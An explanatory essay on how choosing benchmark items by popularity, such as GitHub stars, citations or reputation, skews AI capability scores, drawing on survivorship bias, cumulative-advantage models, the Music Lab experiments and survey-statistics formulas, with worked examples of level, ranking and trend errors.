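# Choosing AI test items by popularity: how it biases capability evaluations

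## Choosing test items by popularity

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score each result, and report a summary figure, usually the share of tasks it solved. A benchmark is an evaluation in a fixed form that others can rerun. Each task in it is called an item, such as a bug to fix, an exam question to answer, or a mathematical conjecture to settle. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

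People read the score on those word problems as evidence about word problems in general, or about reasoning in general. That larger set of tasks is the target population. Generalizing from a few hundred items to the whole population works as it does in an opinion poll. If test builders draw 500 items at random from the population and a system solves 70% of them, its success rate across the population is probably within about four percentage points of 70%, however large the population is.

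*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two readings of a score: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions without differing clearly on the wider set.

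That extra uncertainty accounts for chance in which items are drawn, but not for a selection method that favors some kinds of items, and builders seldom draw at random. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were already at hand, and a further 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

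The builders draw test items from a list called the sampling frame, rather than directly from the target population. In software research the list usually comes from GitHub, a website where developers keep their projects in "repositories" and where any user can give a project a star, roughly a public bookmark. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the instruction files that projects write for AI tools, is unusually open about its frame, which consists of the 22,854 repositories with at least 1,000 stars, recent activity, and one of thirteen programming languages. *Recipe for Discovery* (Gomez, Lovell and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub for projects connected with the ten campuses of the University of California and identified 236,027 repositories. That search set no minimum for stars or recent activity, so the comparison is loose, but it found about ten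 times as many repositories for a single university system as the stricter rule found on all of GitHub.

A popularity signal is a count or mark of attention, such as stars, downloads, citations, press mentions, votes or awards. A popularity filter is any rule or habit that makes an item more likely to enter a test because it has drawn attention. For example, a mathematician who lists ten open problems from memory applies a popularity filter without looking at any numbers.

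### Four forms of the filter

The simplest way to choose test items by popularity is to set a minimum number of GitHub stars. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can build a complete Python library from scratch, following a written specification. It draws its 104 libraries from projects with at least 10 stars, a threshold the paper calls a "minimal proxy" for adoption, maintenance and reliability. Even this low minimum "excludes the vast majority of repositories" on GitHub, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of AI coding tools that used a list with the same threshold. GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of projects, and the study's starting list, which also left out forks (copies of other projects), held 130,621.

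A top-k ranking keeps the k most popular candidates rather than all those above a fixed threshold. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, which measures whether AI reviewers notice bugs that human developers later confirmed. They started with the 1,000 most-starred repositories and kept those with more than 2,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and more than 200 contributors. A project can drop out of a ranking because others became more popular, whereas a threshold would keep it and let the pool grow as more projects qualify.

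Sometimes curators choose test items by reputation rather than by a number such as a star count. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a test of scientific programming, gave priority to software that had become the "de facto standard" in its research field. Its six projects include PySCF for quantum chemistry and RDKit for computational work on molecules. This approach is sensible because such projects gather users, discussion and citations over many years, which the paper treats as a sign of scientific trust. But a second team could not repeat the selection as it could repeat a star count, and it might well choose a different set of projects.

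Selection by popularity is easiest to miss when it is indirect, meaning that the benchmark builder selects for some other quality that popular projects happen to have more of. That quality is usually software tests, the small programs developers keep with their code to check that it works. Benchmark builders reuse these tests to grade an AI's work. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which covers modernising existing code, accepts only projects with "a substantial existing test suite". *DeNovoSWE* (2026), a collection of tasks in which an agent writes a whole project from a document, keeps a project only if it passes at least 90% of its own tests and those tests exercise more than half of its code.

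Neither rule uses stars, but rules like these still favour starred projects. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, looked for test files in several groups of 335 GitHub repositories. They found test files in 57.0% of a control group of mostly little-starred projects and in 94.6% of the most-starred projects on the site. Among projects with tests, the median number of test files was 15 in the control group and 327 in the most-starred group.

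Age could explain some of that, since the control projects were all young. Hora and colleagues also examined recent popular projects similar to the control group in age and programming language, and 88.4% of those had tests. If a builder required at least 49 test files, about two-thirds of the recent popular projects would qualify, against at most about 14% of the control group, by a rough calculation from their quartiles. A popular project would be more than four times as likely to be included, even though the builder never considered stars.

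*The Impact of Documentation on Test Engagement in Pull Requests in OSS* (2026), however, reports no correlation between a project's stars and how often its pull requests touch tests. Popular projects seem to have more tests, but their contributors don't seem to change tests more often. If so, a rule that each fix must come with a test should bias a benchmark toward popular projects less than a rule about a project's whole test suite.

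Benchmark builders often combine several popularity filters. SWE-bench is a widely used bug-fixing test based on 12 Python projects. Two of them supply over half the items, according to *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025). *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extends the test to seven other programming languages. Its builders required more than 500 stars (a threshold), favoured projects often recommended in Google results for words such as "popular" and "well-maintained" (reputation), and required automated testing (an indirect filter). They describe the result as "representative of real-world, production-level codebases", but none of these steps checks that claim about the target population.

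### Why builders choose this way

Benchmark builders select repositories by popularity in large part because it is convenient. GitHub's search service accepts a minimum star count, so a builder can get a sampling frame from a single query. No comparable query returns a representative sample of working software. A low minimum also excludes much material that nobody would want in a test, such as class exercises, empty repositories and experiments abandoned after an afternoon.

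Popular projects also yield more usable items. Yang and colleagues started from 304,601 pull requests with about 1.4 million review discussions. They discarded the obviously useless discussions and sampled 8,639 of the rest, of which 865, about one in ten, contained a bug of the kind they needed. At that rate, a small project with twenty decent review comments would supply about two items, and the evaluators would still have to get its code running.

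The builder also needs a way to mark the answers, and a project with clear documentation and a thorough test suite already supplies much of one. For *NL2Repo-Bench*, annotators ran each candidate project's own tests and kept only the projects that passed all of them. Without that step, an AI system might fail an item because the project itself was broken.

Popular test items also make results easier for readers to interpret. A chemist who uses RDKit every week has some idea of what it means for an agent to fix a bug in it, but learns much less from a success on a package with four users, even if that bug was harder to fix.

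### Selection bias and the returning aircraft

Test items chosen for good reasons can still be atypical. Selection bias is the error that arises when test items differ systematically from the target population, and adding more items chosen the same way does not remove it. Testing a model on ten thousand bugs from famous projects gives a precise estimate of its performance on famous projects, but that estimate may not hold for other projects.

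For CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues also ran their reviewers on code from outside the sampling frame. On 1,000 items from public projects, the best reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs. If those items were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points either way. On 800 further items from two large private repositories at one company, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. This drop does not measure the effect of popularity, because private corporate code differs from public code in many other respects. The company's bugs more often required knowledge of the surrounding project, and its code was certainly not in the models' training data. The comparison does show that changing the population can move a score by much more than the usual margin of error.

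Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises when only the cases that survived some process can be seen. CRBugBench has a little of it by design, because its builders excluded abandoned software by dropping any project with no activity in the past year.

The usual illustration is a story about Second World War bombers, whose central idea is authentic though its details may be embellished. In the story, American officers notice that returning planes have most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and propose to armour it. The mathematician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there did not come back. For *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked the story against the surviving record and found eight technical memoranda, only one of them about the different sections of a plane, and no advice on armour. A postscript cites partial support from W.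 Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the same wartime research group. Wallis later wrote that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the planes missing from the data.

The memoranda themselves are more useful than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime papers, works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose that earlier hits do not weaken it. A plane with two hits then returns with probability q², so dividing the 29 returners by q² estimates how many planes took two hits in all. If enemy fire caused every loss, 160 planes took at least one hit, and therefore

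68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

which gives q of about 0.85.

The next step separates the parts of the plane:

chance of surviving a hit on a part = (the part's share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of all hits) × q.

Nobody can count all the hits, so Wald assumes they fall in proportion to surface area. The engines account for 26.9% of the surface but only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. A hit to the engines brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit there is fatal only 5% of the time.

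The whole argument depends on the surface areas, and Wald proves that it needs them or something like them. If every hole in every returning plane is in the same area, the enemy's guns may never reach the rest of the plane, or every hit on the rest may be fatal. The returning planes look identical in both cases, so the analyst needs other information to decide between them. Wald suggests using the known spread of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets.

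A benchmark of popular projects has the same limitation. If it contains no obscure or badly documented code, nobody can tell from its scores alone how a system would do on such code. Evaluators would have to collect a sample of it, or at least find out how it differs from the code in the test.

The most direct effect of choosing test items by popularity is reduced coverage, because a topic that draws little attention may supply no items. Popularity can also make items look harder or easier. A famous open problem seems hard because so many people have failed to solve it, while a famous bug may seem easy because the fix was in the model's training data. Developers can also game the test if they know it will draw on the most-starred projects, by preparing a system for those projects. Its score will then rise whether or not it has improved at anything else.

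## What stars, citations and votes record

A GitHub star records that somebody clicked a button, and a citation records that somebody listed a paper as a reference. Test builders who filter on these counts usually want to select for something else, such as quality, importance or wide use. How well the counts indicate those things depends on why people star and cite, and on whether they look at the existing count first.

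### Why people give stars

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked GitHub users why they had starred popular projects. They identified the last person to star each of the 5,000 most-starred repositories and, after some exclusions, emailed 4,370 people, of whom 791 replied. Respondents answered in their own words and could give several reasons. Just over half (52.5%) had starred the project because they liked it, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and only 36.7% mentioned using it. Some may have used the project without saying so, but a star is still weak evidence of use.

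Among survey respondents who answered the question, 73% said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. One called the count one of the most important factors, while another noticed only whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars. The count therefore affects the behaviour it is supposed to record, because a project with many stars attracts more users, and some of them add stars of their own.

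Publicity also raises star counts. Borges and Valente asked 115 developers why their projects had gained stars slowly or quickly. Of the 22 whose projects had grown explosively, 16 credited posts on social media, mostly on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Six credited the quality of the code or documentation. The source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer gained 19,270 stars in two weeks, although it is a historical document that no longer needs bug fixes. Some projects buy stars.

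### Cumulative advantage

Sociologists described the same feedback in science long before GitHub existed. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton used interviews with American Nobel laureates, along with scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks, to argue that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The effect is named after a verse in Matthew's gospel that promises more to those who already have.

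Merton also wrote about "the forty-first chair". The French Academy has forty seats, so somebody just misses however good the candidates are. Descartes and Molière never had a seat. Prizes also separate people of nearly equal merit, so a test built from prize-winning papers would leave out work that was nearly as good.

This feedback is an example of cumulative advantage, the tendency of things that already have attention to gain more of it. *A general theory of bibliometric and other cumulative advantage processes* (Price, 1976) gave it a mathematical form. In the model, success raises the chance of further success, but a lack of success doesn't lower it, so a paper's chances of being cited later don't fall if nobody cites it this year.

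Each new paper cites m earlier ones on average, and each citation goes to an existing paper with a probability proportional to k + 1, where k is the number of citations that paper already has. Without the added 1, no paper could ever receive its first citation. Under this rule, a paper with 19 citations is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with a single citation.

Now let p(k) be the share of papers that have exactly k citations. A paper joins this group when it goes from k − 1 citations to k, and leaves when it gains another. In a large field the shares settle down, and balancing the arrivals against the departures gives

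p(k) = p(k − 1) × k ÷ (k + 2 + 1/m), starting from p(0) = (m + 1) ÷ (2m + 1).

For large k, the share of papers with k citations is proportional to k^−(2 + 1/m). Statisticians call this a heavy tail because very large counts, though rare, are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential decline.

The table compares two fields in which each paper cites ten others and papers receive ten citations on average. Citations follow Price's rule in one field and go to existing papers chosen at random in the other.

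| Citations received | Price's rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% of papers | 9% of papers |
| At least 100 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 14,000 |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | practically none |

Every paper in this calculation has the same merit, so only luck and timing separate a paper with a thousand citations from one with none. Under Price's rule, in a field of 100,000 papers, the 1,000th to appear would receive about 65 citations on average, while the 50,000th would receive fewer than one.

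Real papers and software projects differ in merit, and GitHub does not fit the prediction about timing. Among the 5,000 most-starred repositories, Borges and Valente found practically no correlation between stars and age (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One tool for starting web projects had 19,083 stars after five months, while a repository more than nine years old had 1,883. The comparison is a little unfair to Price, because a young project has to grow unusually fast to enter the top 5,000. But it suggests that bursts of publicity and differences between projects can overcome a late start.

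We would expect a lopsided distribution of stars or citations whether popularity came from merit or mostly from luck. Separating the two would require running history several times with the same repositories and papers.

### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked for free. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. To keep existing reputations from affecting the results, the researchers excluded bands that had toured widely or already drew heavy traffic online. A student-radio DJ and a music editor then checked the list and recognised none of the bands.

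The website assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In each experiment, the researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors saw only the downloads from their own world, where every count started at zero. Because the worlds also had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, any difference between them in a song's success had to come from chance and from people following one another.

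*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares two experiments that displayed songs' download counts differently. The earlier one showed the songs in a grid, in random order, with the counts beside them, where they were easy to miss. A visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was most popular at that moment, and about a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the later experiment, which made the counts hard to miss by showing a ranked list with the most-downloaded song at the top, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%, respectively.

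Success became more unequal as a result. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song is downloaded equally often and approaches 1 when one song gets nearly all the downloads. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight grid worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the eight ranked-list worlds. In the later experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 for visitors who saw no counts and were shown the songs in random order.

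The winners also changed from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first of the 48 songs in one world and 40th in another, according to *Bit by Bit*, Salganik's later book on social research. To measure this for all the songs, the researchers took each song's share of the downloads and averaged the difference between every pair of worlds. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data, gives the average gap as 1.27 percentage points for the ranked list. Random halves of the independent group differed by only about 0.4 points. An average song among 48 has a 2.1% share, so the average gap between two worlds was more than half of that.

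Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent condition, where nobody could see what others had downloaded. Songs that did well there also tended to do well in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. The best songs' market shares were the least predictable. Picking only the top few songs from one world would probably yield decent songs, but would miss others just as good that had been unlucky there.

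Popularity also depended on who was voting. Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older than the original visitors and came from more countries. The songs' popularity was about as unequal as before, but their order changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with the original, mostly young audience, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with the new one. GitHub stars likewise come from people who browse GitHub, and their favourites may not be the programs that a hospital or a payroll office relies on.

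The reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues suggests that a bad start can keep mattering even after many people have voted. They found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether people downloaded a song after hearing it. Listeners apparently judged for themselves, but only among the songs they had tried, and the counts made them more likely to try songs that were already ahead. Krumme and colleagues built a model of this two-step process and ran it for 100,000 listens, about forty times as many as in a real world of the experiment. The differences between worlds fell to about 1% of their earlier size without visible counts, but by only about a third with them. The simulation used a fixed set of songs, so the figures may not apply to a market where new songs keep arriving.

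Another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of its 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking as if it were real. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

Music Lab was a small, artificial market. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside it, where advertising, reviews and press coverage also direct attention. A developer choosing a software library has more at stake than a teenager choosing a free song, and may choose more carefully. The experiment does not show how far that care offsets the extra publicity.

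### Reliable findings and neglected genes

Researchers can see what others have cited when they choose what to cite, so science has no independent condition to compare citation counts with. Replication offers another comparison, because it tests whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat a study. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared the citation counts of studies repeated by three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

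Studies that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations to a failed study acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. If so, papers with surprising results get more attention but are less likely to be right.

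The size of that gap is open to doubt. The three projects repeated fewer than 150 studies in total, and citation counts have heavy tails, so a few famous papers can account for much of a difference in averages. *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Youyou and Uzzi, 2020) had described papers that failed to replicate as spreading through the literature about as quickly as those that replicated. A replication can also fail because of its own flaws. It is safer to conclude that citations in these fields are a poor guide to which findings are reliable, whether or not they favour unreliable ones.

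Attention can also depend on how easy something is to study. Biomedical research concentrates on a minority of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. *Large-Scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what was known about related genes in laboratory organisms, predicted the number of papers about a gene quite accurately. The same information helped to predict when scientists first reported on the gene and how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on research into it.

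Many of these properties affect how easily a laboratory could study the gene with the methods of earlier decades. Researchers in the 1980s wrote papers about genes that were easy to work with, and those papers gave later researchers a reason and a starting point for further work on the same genes. Some of the neglected genes may be important in disease. Benchmark builders who require a thorough test suite also favour projects that are convenient to work with.

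### Starred projects and the rest of GitHub

Software researchers have been choosing projects by stars for years, and some have checked how this affects their results. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 papers that used a subset of GitHub, drawn from three years of a conference on mining software repositories. Twenty-one selected projects by stars, ten used other thresholds, five sampled at random, and five gave too little information to tell.

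Maj and colleagues compared the 1,000 most-starred Java projects with a random sample of a million Java projects, and the 1,000 most-starred Python projects with a random sample of 200,000 Python projects. They measured a project's age as the time between its first recorded change and its latest. For Java, the median age was 7 days in the random sample and 2,581 days, or about seven years, among the most-starred projects. For Python, the medians were 46 days and 1,440 days.

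The typical popular project also had at least one very experienced contributor. Maj and colleagues scored each developer by the largest number n for which the developer had made at least n changes in each of n projects, and gave each project the score of its highest-scoring developer. The median project scored 2 in both Java and Python, while the median among the most-starred projects was 19 for Java and 15.5 for Python.

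Trivial projects account for some of this difference. But when Maj and colleagues removed the most trivial ones by setting minimums for code, age and activity, the starred projects still did not resemble the rest. Many of the starred projects had also been inactive for years. People rarely take a star back, so a project can still rank highly long after everyone has stopped working on it.

Stars also don't guarantee that a project contains much software. For each of five attributes, including age, amount of code and number of developers, Maj and colleagues took the 20 starred Java projects and 20 starred Python projects with the lowest values, 200 in all. They classified these by hand and judged none useful for research on code. Of the Java projects, 43% were tiny interface components or plugins and 17% were tutorials or examples. Of the Python projects, 32% were valid but extremely small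 and 21% were research code developed elsewhere and put on GitHub for sharing. Others held interview questions, course materials, games or knitting patterns.

These 200 were the lowest-scoring starred projects, not a random sample of them, so the exercise shows what can get through a star filter but not how often it happens. Borges and Valente provide a better guide to the frequency. They classified all 5,000 projects in their own list and found that 8.6% were tutorials, books, lists of links or similar material. They also found moderate correlations between stars and the number of contributors (0.50) and between stars and forks (0.56). Stars therefore carry some information about how active a project is, but a builder who cares about activity could count the contributors directly.

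A sample drawn from a star ranking can also be hard to reproduce because the ranking changes. Nakamaru and colleagues, in a paper that Maj and colleagues examined, used a list of the 1,000 most-starred Java projects. Over a short period in late 2019, 2,814 different projects appeared on that list. Another team running the same query a few weeks later could have started from a noticeably different set.

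To find out whether any of this changes research findings, Maj and colleagues repeated several studies with projects chosen in other ways. Nakamaru and colleagues had studied method chaining, in which a programmer writes several operations in a row, joined by dots, each acting on the result of the one before. They reported that the share of Java projects containing a chain of more than seven operations rose from 42% in 2010 to 50% in 2018, and took this as evidence that the style was spreading.

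Maj and colleagues drew samples of 250 projects for each of the two years. The share with long chains rose by 13 percentage points among top-starred projects, but changed by −2, 0.6 and 0.7 points in three random samples of all Java projects. With samples of this size, chance alone could move any one of these figures by up to about nine points, but it is much less likely to explain why the starred sample rose by 13 while all three random samples stayed near zero. Programmers on popular projects probably took up longer chains, but the trend does not seem to extend to Java programmers in general.

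This reproduction had weaknesses. Maj and colleagues had to write their own chain-detecting program because the original was no longer available, and their random samples included the trivial projects that most researchers would leave out. They accept that a sample restricted to more developed projects might have come closer to the original result.

The choice of projects mattered less in other cases. A tool for correcting code formatting had 94% precision on 19 highly starred JavaScript projects, meaning 94% of the problems it flagged were real. On ten random selections of developed projects, its precision was between 90% and 95%, although it was significantly lower on three of the selections than on the original 19 projects.

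A study of type annotations in Python, which are optional notes stating what kind of data a piece of code expects, held up better still. It had looked at top-starred projects and concluded that few projects used annotations. Maj and colleagues, working with the original researchers, replaced those projects with randomly chosen ones and reached the same conclusion. However, 5.5% of recorded changes in the starred projects touched an annotation, more than twice the 2.1% in the random sample. The starred projects were therefore a reliable guide to whether annotations were common, but not to how common they were. Benchmark scores also measure an amount, so they can be distorted in the same way.

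## How a popularity filter changes a score

A popularity filter distorts a score only if it favours items on which the model does unusually well or badly. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the size of the distortion.

### The size of the bias

Give each item in the target population two numbers. Let w be its chance of entering the test, and let y be the model's success on it: 1 if the model solves the item, 0 if it fails, or a fraction if it succeeds on some attempts. Write E[ ] for an average over the whole population. The score that readers want is E[y]. A filtered test counts each item in proportion to its chance of selection, so on average it reports

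E[wy] ÷ E[w].

The covariance of w and y, written Cov(w, y), is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or E[wy] − E[w]E[y]. Subtracting E[y] from the filtered score therefore gives

filtered score − population score = Cov(w, y) ÷ E[w].

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) applies the same formula to surveys that anyone online can join, where w is a person's chance of taking part.

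The covariance is positive when the model tends to solve the items the filter favours, and negative when it tends to fail them. Dividing by E[w], the average chance of selection, keeps the size of the test from affecting the bias. If a builder doubles every item's chance of selection, the covariance and E[w] both double, so the bias stays the same.

The bias is zero if every item has the same chance of selection, if the model does equally well on every item, or if selection chance and performance both vary but are uncorrelated. For example, a test built only from projects whose names begin with M would probably be fair, because a project's initial has little to do with how hard its bugs are.

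For a worked example, take 1,000 projects that each supply the same number of tasks. Fifty are popular, and the test uses only those, so w is 1 for the popular projects and 0 for the rest. A model solves 70% of the tasks in popular projects and 40% of the others. Then

- E[w] = 0.05
- E[y] = (0.05 × 0.70) + (0.95 × 0.40) = 0.415
- E[wy] = 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035
- Cov(w, y) = 0.035 − (0.05 × 0.415) = 0.01425

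and the bias is 0.01425 ÷ 0.05 = 0.285. The test reports 70%, the true rate is 41.5%, and the formula gives the gap of 28.5 points. There is a shortcut for filters that shut some items out entirely and treat the rest alike, which Bethlehem uses for people without internet access. It multiplies the share left out by the difference between the two groups: 0.95 × 30 points = 28.5 points.

The true rate, and therefore the bias, depends on the target population. The 41.5% figure counts every project equally. If the score were meant to represent tasks instead, and each popular project had ten times as many tasks as an ordinary one, the true rate would be about 50% and the bias about 20 points.

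Lowering the star threshold should usually shrink the bias, because it adds items that are harder for the model. This would not happen if the model did best on moderately popular items. *FormulaCode* (2026), which tests how well coding agents can speed up large programs, reports some evidence of this pattern. Its agents did worse than human experts in the least-starred fifth of repositories and were most competitive in the middle of the range. The scores are relative to the experts' results, so they partly reflect how much room for improvement the experts had left. Even the repositories in the least-starred fifth had 133 to 202 stars, far more than most projects on GitHub.

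This kind of error is a level error, meaning the score is too high or too low as an estimate for the population. It undermines claims about amounts, such as "this agent can fix 70% of our bugs" or "this model is still below the danger threshold". The error is larger when a model does much better on some kinds of items than others, whatever caused the uneven sampling. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and removed items from overrepresented subject areas. Overall scores changed substantially on benchmarks where models did much better in some areas than others, and stayed comparatively stable on the rest.

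### Weak correlations and large errors

The formula can also use a correlation, which is easier to interpret than a covariance because it always lies between −1 and 1. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives a version that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that the test includes, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between an item being in the test and being solved.

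Suppose the test in the example includes every task from the 50 popular projects, and the model either solves a task or doesn't. Then σ is about 0.49, the middle term is √19, or about 4.4, and ρ is about 0.13. Most researchers would call that a weak correlation, but it moves the score by 28.5 points because the filter keeps so few of the tasks. If the filter kept half of all tasks, the same correlation would move the score by about 6.5 points.

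Meng's formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly drawn items that would have the same typical error as the filtered test. In the example it is three, so even if the popular projects supplied thousands of tasks, their score would estimate the score on the whole population about as accurately as three randomly drawn tasks.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) examines a milder bias. Its sample contained 5% of the available cases, and the correlation was 0.029. For a pass-or-fail outcome near 50%, that would shift the score by about six points. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Meng warns that when a sample is biased, more data makes us more confident in the wrong answer.

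Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size. These examples do not reduce the bias if builders model them on items from popular projects.

Bethlehem gives a real example from the 2006 Dutch parliamentary election. Three polls used web panels that people had chosen to join, with samples of 1,000 to 2,500. Even after adjusting for the make-up of their panels, the pollsters missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party. A survey of a random sample of 2,600 people missed by an average of 0.36 seats. That survey was conducted face to face, which could explain part of the difference, but its larger sample cannot explain much of it.

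The formula assumes that the evaluators measure y correctly. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, criticize Meng's framework for not accounting for measurement error. Obscure projects tend to have fewer tests, and a thin test suite may pass a bad fix or reject a good one. Adding such projects could therefore reduce selection bias but increase grading errors.

### When the better model comes second

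A buyer choosing between two models may not care whether both scores are too high, as long as the better model comes first. Suppose model A solves 75% of the popular tasks and 40% of the others, while model B solves 65% and 50%. The filtered test puts A ten points ahead. Over the whole population, with the same 1,000 projects, the scores are

A: (0.05 × 75) + (0.95 × 40) = 41.75%

B: (0.05 × 65) + (0.95 × 50) = 50.75%

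so B is nine points better. This is a ranking error, and it damages any claim that one model, or one way of training a model, is better than another.

The order reverses because the filter adds 33.25 points to A's score and only 14.25 to B's. If it added the same amount to each, it would inflate both scores without changing their order. Model A should rank first only if more than half of the tasks in the target population come from popular projects.

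Experiments on existing benchmarks suggest that large reversals are uncommon when evaluators change the mix of items. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) selected the items from five benchmarks on which no family of models did unexpectedly well or badly. They then ranked other models on those items alone. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.900 and 0.948, so roughly 95% to 97% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The changes in order were among nearly tied models, and Zheng and Yang advise against giving much weight to a gap of less than one point without checking that it remains when the items change.

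*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) made larger changes to the mix. It repeatedly built 1,000-item tests in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of well-known evaluations. The overall ranking could stay largely the same while individual pairs of models changed places, and sometimes the best choice of model changed.

These results are only partly reassuring, because both experiments rearranged items already in benchmarks and so could not show the effect of adding kinds of task that builders had never collected. Zheng and Yang also deliberately kept the balance of topics and difficulty the same.

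### Progress over time

A biased test can still measure progress correctly if the bias stays the same. If a model's successor gains ten points on popular tasks and ten on all the others, the filtered test correctly shows a gain of ten. The measured trend is wrong when the gap between scores on popular and other items changes. The table continues the example through two more years of invented results.

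| | Popular tasks (the reported score) | Other tasks | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% | 40% | 41.5% |
| Second year | 85% | 42% | 44.2% |
| Third year | 87% | 62% | 63.3% |

In the second year, the measured gain is 15 points, but the real gain is under three. In the third year, the measured gain is only two points because few unsolved popular tasks remain, while the real gain is about 19. Someone who saw only the measured scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped in the year when it was fastest. Errors like these distort estimates of the speed of progress and forecasts that extend the trend.

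A very large online survey about COVID-19 poorly estimated how many Americans had received a vaccine, and critics used Meng's formula to show how little its size improved those estimates. Reinhart and Tibshirani, whose research group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the survey, replied that the formula applies only to estimates of a population's level, and that the survey did well at what it was designed to do. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also concludes that such surveys can help reveal relative changes, despite getting the overall rate wrong.

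The same may not be true of AI benchmarks. Developers can train their models on popular projects, while people did not study for the COVID-19 survey. If the gap in scores between popular and less popular projects depends on training, it may change with each new model. Trends in popular software also may not hold for other software, as with the long method chains in Java. To check for a trend error, evaluators would have to test several generations of models on both popular and less popular projects.

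### Traits that look opposed

A popularity filter can also create a pattern that does not exist in the target population. For example, the population might consist of 100 open problems, 50 important and 50 unimportant, with 25 of each simple to state. Importance and simplicity are then independent in the population.

Now suppose a problem becomes well known if it has either trait. The 25 problems with neither drop out, which leaves 75. Half of the important problems are still simple to state, but now all of the unimportant ones are, because they could not have become well known otherwise. Among well-known problems, the traits have a correlation of −0.5, so important problems seem harder to state.

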